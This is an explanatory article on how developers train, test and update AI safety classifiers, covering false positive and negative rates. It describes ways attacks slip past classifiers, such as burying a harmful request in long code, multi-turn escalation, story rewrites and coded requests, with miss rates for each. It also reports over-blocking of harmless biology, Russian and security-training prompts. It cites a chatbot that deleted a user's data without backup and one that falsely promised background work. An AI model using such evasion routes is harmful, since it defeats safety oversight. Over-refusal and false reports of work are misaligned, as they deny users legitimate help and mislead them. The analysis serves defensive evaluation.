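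Markov and colleagues compared active learning with random selection over three rounds. Both versions started from 6,000 public examples and added about 2,000 labelled examples per round from a pool of 500,000. About 40% of the examples chosen by active learning broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. For self-harm, the shares were 1.85% and 0.09%, or about 37 and two examples per round.

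The classifier trained with active learning also improved more in every category on a test set of about 5,500 examples from live traffic. If OpenAI drew that set at random, only about five examples would involve self-harm, so the size of the gain in the rarest categories is uncertain.

In another of their experiments, other data was a poor substitute for labelled traffic. The next table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a classifier that ranks every harmful example above every harmless one and, when harm is rare, close to 0 for random guessing.

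| Category | 90,000 public examples | Plus 69,000 synthetic | Plus 60,000 from live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |

Part of the final improvement could come from having more data of any kind. But for self-harm, the synthetic examples raised the score by 0.023, while a similar number of live examples raised it by 0.535.

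OpenAI also checked the annotators' work. For each category, auditors reviewed ten examples that annotators had marked as harmful and ten that the classifier scored as more likely harmful than not. Periodically, the team split the training data in half, trained a model on each half, and used each model to look for wrong labels in the other half. If more than 30% of a sample of suspicious labels were wrong, annotators relabelled all the suspicious examples. These checks depend on a classifier to find harm that annotators missed, so they will tend to overlook mistakes that the annotators and the classifier both make.

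OpenAI staff looked for weaknesses in each new version of the classifier before releasing it. One version gave high hate scores to text containing "#", probably because many of its hateful training examples were tweets. To correct this, the team added synthetic examples and changed the mixture of training data. OpenAI kept its live test data private, and the paper gives no false positive or false negative rate for the service in use.

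### Writing rules that generate the training data

Anthropic trains its classifiers for dangerous weapons information on examples labelled according to written rules, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) call a *constitution* in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The constitution lists forbidden categories, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category, and other software translates, paraphrases or disguises them. Each example takes its label from its category, so nobody has to label the examples individually.

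If the company changes a rule, it can generate new examples and retrain the classifier without waiting for suitable traffic, which makes this a good remedy for concept shift. However, somebody has to think of the new category first, and the language model has to write examples that resemble what users send. Sharma and colleagues got their additional harmless examples from contractors rather than from Claude's traffic, so a new harmless use wouldn't enter the training data automatically.

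The developers' first prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. They then greatly expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and used more varied training examples. With the original rules, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the improved method wrongly refused about 1.74%. The paper's headline figure, a 0.38 percentage point increase in refusals, comes from a version with rules about chemical weapons only. That increase represents about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations.

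That version blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, including kinds that its training had not covered. Without the classifiers, the model refused 14% of the attempts. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

The next update followed the discovery of two kinds of attack that could get past the classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate prompt and response classifiers with one that evaluates each response together with its prompt. To save computation, a probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The final score combines the probe's score with the larger classifier's.

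Anthropic tested this system on live traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a *shadow deployment*, where the new version scored conversations without affecting them. The system would have refused 0.05% of queries. The next table compares it with earlier designs.

| Design | Cost relative to the previous generation | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% |
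| One classifier for whole exchanges | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% from the earlier paper, which suggests that refusals fell by almost 90%. Their own measurement of the previous generation, 0.073%, implies a fall of about a third. The final design also refused slightly more than the two intermediate designs, although those were protecting other versions of Claude and may have received different traffic. The reduction in computation is much clearer than the reduction in refusals.

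The results also show that a threshold can refuse different shares of public and live data. Cunningham and colleagues set the second design's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but it refused 0.038% of live queries. The live rate could as easily have been higher than planned.

In a shadow deployment, the model also still answers requests that the new version would have blocked, which avoids the gap that blocking creates in the logs. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many of the would-be refusals were correct. Their test month included students' winter break, so the refusal rate could be higher during term if harmless chemistry homework causes some of the false alarms.

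Human testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the final system and found one serious vulnerability. This is good evidence of resistance to determined attackers, but the figure can't be converted into a false negative rate for ordinary traffic. Developers also have to retrain or at least recalibrate the probe for each new model, as the earlier experiments on model updates showed.

### Probes that failed on long prompts

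Before release, Google DeepMind tested its probes for weaknesses on kinds of prompt that differed from the training data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Security experts labelled many of the examples, and Google generated others synthetically. Most training prompts were short, but some test prompts contained around a million *tokens*, the pieces of text that a language model processes.

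The simplest probe scores each token and takes the average:

*score = (1/n) Σ w · x_j*

Here *x_j* is the list of activations for token *j*, *w* is the probe's list of weights and *n* is the number of tokens. A harmful request of 100 tokens accounts for half of the tokens averaged in a 200-token prompt, but only one in 9,000 if an attacker puts it inside 900,000 tokens of code. An *attention probe* learns to give important tokens more weight, but in the test it still missed most attacks in long prompts.

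| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
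| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

Training on long prompts solved the length problem but cost 22 times as much, because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. A cheaper probe, trained only on short prompts, did almost as well on long ones. It calculates a weighted average for each run of ten tokens and uses the highest.

Using the highest score has its own danger. If each window has a probability *ε* of a false alarm and the windows are independent, the probability of at least one among *n* windows is

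*1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ*

If each window has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm (*ε*), a prompt with 1,000 windows has a 0.1% chance of at least one, and a prompt with 900,000 has a 59% chance. These figures assume that windows are independent, which real ones aren't, but false alarms on long prompts were a problem in practice. One design that used the highest-scoring tokens caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

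Better handling of length helped much less with other shifts. The window probe still missed about a quarter of new conversations that become malicious over several turns, even though its training data included conversations of this kind. It also missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories, a type of attack that was not in its training data.

Kramár and colleagues also tested a combination in which the probe classifies clear cases and passes uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With about 8% of prompts passed on, the combination had a lower error than either classifier alone, although the margins of error were wide. It can't catch attacks that the probe confidently classifies as harmless, because those prompts aren't passed to Flash.

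The overall results depend on how heavily each type of mistake is weighted. Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses. They write that one of their probes outperformed every language model they tested, but in their results its weighted error was 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google has used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini, but the published error rates come from test sets rather than from that deployment.

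### Classifiers that read the rules

OpenAI has developed classifiers that don't need retraining when a rule changes. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two public models that take a written policy and a text as input, then reason about whether the text breaks the policy. OpenAI uses a similar system internally, Safety Reasoner, which it trained to match human experts' judgements.

An ordinary classifier computes *f(x)* from the text *x*, and its rules are built into its weights. A classifier that reads its policy computes *g(x, policy)*, so a company that decides to allow explicit fiction for adults can change the policy without changing the weights. OpenAI had to do something similar when it tested these models on the public dataset from Markov and colleagues' paper. Its rules had changed since 2022, so it adapted one of the policies to fit the dataset's old labels.

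The ability to understand *x* still comes from the weights. Suppose a policy forbids instructions for making poisons, and a user asks for them in a new code. The rule already covers the request, so rewriting it won't help a model that can't decode the message. A more specific rule might help a model that understands the text but overlooks its purpose, though somebody would have to notice the new trick before writing that rule.

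Safety reasoning also takes a lot of computing power, up to 16% of the total in some of OpenAI's recent launches. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, small trained classifiers therefore decide which text Safety Reasoner examines. If a small classifier passes on 95% of harmful text and Safety Reasoner recognises 95% of the harmful text it receives, together they catch about 90%. The small classifier can also go out of date. If a new rule covers a subject it was never trained to select, changing the policy won't bring that text to Safety Reasoner.

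OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. The policy's wording and length also affect accuracy, and OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* gives advice on both. A company should therefore test a revised policy on labelled examples before using it, as it would a retrained classifier. The method's great advantage is that a company can start enforcing a new rule the same day, then train a cheaper classifier once it has enough examples.

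### Finding harms that nobody has listed

A written policy or list of categories can cover only problems that somebody has anticipated. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) looked for unanticipated problems by examining how ChatGPT's users reacted. Language models searched past conversations for users who became more upset or frustrated, judged whether ChatGPT had caused the change, and then grouped similar problems.

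Some of ChatGPT's mistakes are not the kind that a classifier for violence or hate is designed to detect. One user made an ambiguous request for a program to delete selected data from a spreadsheet, and ChatGPT wrote one that deleted entire rows without making a backup. The mistake became obvious only when the user complained that all the data had gone. In another conversation, ChatGPT kept promising to work in the background, which it couldn't do, while the user waited for hours.

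Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. Searching only these conversations is a more efficient way to find violations, but it could still miss most of them. For example, if mood worsened in 10% of 100,000 conversations, and 2% of those contained a violation compared with 1% of the rest, there would be 200 violations in the first group and 900 in the second. The search would cover only 18% of the violations.

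The method works worst for harms that users like. A user may be pleased to get help with a crime or to have ChatGPT affirm a false belief. A long coding task with a single human prompt may also contain no user reaction. A company therefore needs to examine some ordinary conversations too, as OpenAI does when it audits simulated replies before a release.

Sheahan checked the judges' findings for three models against what OpenAI already knew about them. Without being told what to look for, the judges found that GPT-5 was less warm than GPT-4o and made fewer false statements. This shows that the method can find real differences, though these were already known. In a separate test against expert labels, newer judges were better at finding problems and rating their severity. A company that switches to a newer judge may therefore find more problems even if its chatbot hasn't become worse.

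Once developers confirm a pattern, they can write a rule for it, collect examples and add it to the list of harms they measure. Sheahan proposes using the findings to find gaps in the Model Spec and in research, but doesn't report a case in which they led to a new classifier.

### Correcting classifiers that blocked too much

User complaints can also reveal false positives that the developer's tests missed. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with an updated classifier, users of Claude Code filed more than 30 reports of wrongly blocked content in April 2026, according to SC Media. The blocked material included prompts in Russian and exercises for cybersecurity students. Some users whom Anthropic had exempted from its cybersecurity restrictions said that the exemption didn't work through the API. The number of complaints doesn't give an error rate, because most affected users probably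 never filed a report and nobody outside Anthropic knows how many requests the classifier handled.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a more capable model, in June 2026, it chose to block too much at first. It was worried that the model could help someone develop a biological weapon, so its classifier caught almost all questions about biology, and a less capable Claude model answered them instead. Anthropic calls this a *fallback*. It also set a larger "safety margin" for Fable 5 than for earlier models, which means the classifier blocks more requests that are probably harmless.

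Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company corrected the classifier about two months later. Staff rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and asked internal and external experts for comments. They then generated new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users should now have less trouble with questions about symptoms or laboratory results, but the classifier still blocks professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

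Anthropic doesn't say how the update affected the false negative rate. Raising the threshold would also have reduced fallbacks, but it would have let more harmful requests through. The retrained classifier may well separate harmful from harmless requests better, as Anthropic intended, but the 85% figure alone isn't enough to show this.

The cybersecurity classifier changed in the opposite direction. Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 worldwide around the beginning of July with a new classifier, which it acknowledged flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that the company sorts cybersecurity prompts into those it allows, monitors or blocks. Monitoring is useful for keeping a classifier current because developers can learn from the requests they let through whether blocking them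 would have been a mistake.

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* gives Anthropic's overall figure for Fable 5 at launch as a fallback in under 5% of sessions. A security specialist quoted by SecurityBrief called this a false positive rate of roughly 5% and said their team had seen far more legitimate prompts blocked. These accounts could both be correct if fallbacks are concentrated among security specialists. For example, if specialists account for 2% of sessions and half of those trigger a fallback, while 4% of all other sessions do, the overall rate is about 4.9%.

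Developers and users may disagree about what counts as a false positive. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that could serve either attack or defence. A security tester whose request is blocked this way counts it as a false positive, although the block follows the company's rules. A published false positive rate is hard to interpret unless the developer says which definition it used.

Some of Fable 5's other safeguards were invisible at first, so affected users couldn't tell that a classifier had intervened. Fortune (2026) reported sharp criticism from AI researchers, including people who usually agree with Anthropic about safety. Within days Anthropic apologised and made these fallbacks visible (its statement is reproduced in Willison, 2026). It explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because attackers can probe them, while invisible ones can be narrower and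 cause fewer false positives. But users can't report false positives from a safeguard they can't see, so the developer loses a way to find them.

Anthropic combined these classifiers with staged access. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and initially went only to selected organisations. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes Fable 5 as the first step towards wider access, with further steps to follow as the classifiers improve. Similarly, OpenAI often applies strict policies when it launches a model and adjusts them as it learns about the risks.

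Starting strictly is sensible when one missed request could do great harm, since the developer can correct a false positive later. But early traffic is a poor guide to traffic after access widens, because selected security organisations use a model differently from the public and have little reason to attack its safeguards. Anthropic also has a programme that gives verified life scientists more permissive versions of Claude. If many of them switch to those versions, a larger share of the remaining requests about dangerous biology may come from people with bad intentions. The access programme would then have caused a prevalence shift in the ordinary classifier's traffic.

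### The error rates that companies don't publish

The next table compares the five best-documented approaches.

| System | Reason for an update | Source of labels | Tests of a new version | Published rate on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | New rounds of traffic | Human annotators | Live examples and attempts to find weaknesses | None |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Successful attacks by testers | Written rules and other classifiers | Human attacks and a shadow deployment | 0.05% of queries refused |
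| Fable 5's biology classifier | Deliberate overblocking at launch | Rewritten rules | Check on harmful and harmless requests | No absolute rate |
| Gemini's probes | Failures on unfamiliar test prompts | Experts and synthetic data | Several deliberately different test sets | None |
| Safety Reasoner | Changed rules or new knowledge of risks | Experts' judgements in its original training | Comparisons with other models on labelled sets | None |

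A refusal rate doesn't distinguish correct refusals from false alarms, and none of these sources gives a false negative rate for live traffic. Even the developer would have to review many exchanges to measure one. If reviewers read 3,000 random exchanges that Constitutional Classifiers++ had passed and found none harmful, the harmful share of passed exchanges could still be as high as 0.1% by the rule of three, which is twice the share that the system refused.

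The companies also use different units. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, Cunningham and colleagues counted queries, and Anthropic counted sessions in its launch figure for Fable 5. If a session contains 20 queries and each has an independent 0.05% chance of refusal, about 1% of sessions will contain at least one refusal. A developer could therefore appear to have cut refusals twentyfold just by switching from sessions to queries.

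Average error rates also hide which users the errors affect. Only about 5% of OpenAI's 2022 training set was non-English, and Markov and colleagues hadn't rigorously tested the classifier in other languages. The 2026 complaints about Russian prompts concern a different company's classifier, but they show why separate error rates for each language and profession would be useful.

Outside testers can check only part of what developers report. The British and American governments' AI institutes attacked some versions of Anthropic's system, which usefully tested its resistance to jailbreaks. Such attacks don't show how often a classifier blocks legitimate requests from people such as nurses or students, and only the company has the traffic needed to measure this. Companies also have more reason to describe successful updates than ones they had to withdraw, so published accounts probably make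 updating look easier than it is.

The published figures can't show how quickly these classifiers go out of date, because they compare different designs at different times. A company could measure this by keeping an old version running in shadow mode and scoring both it and its replacement on each audit sample.
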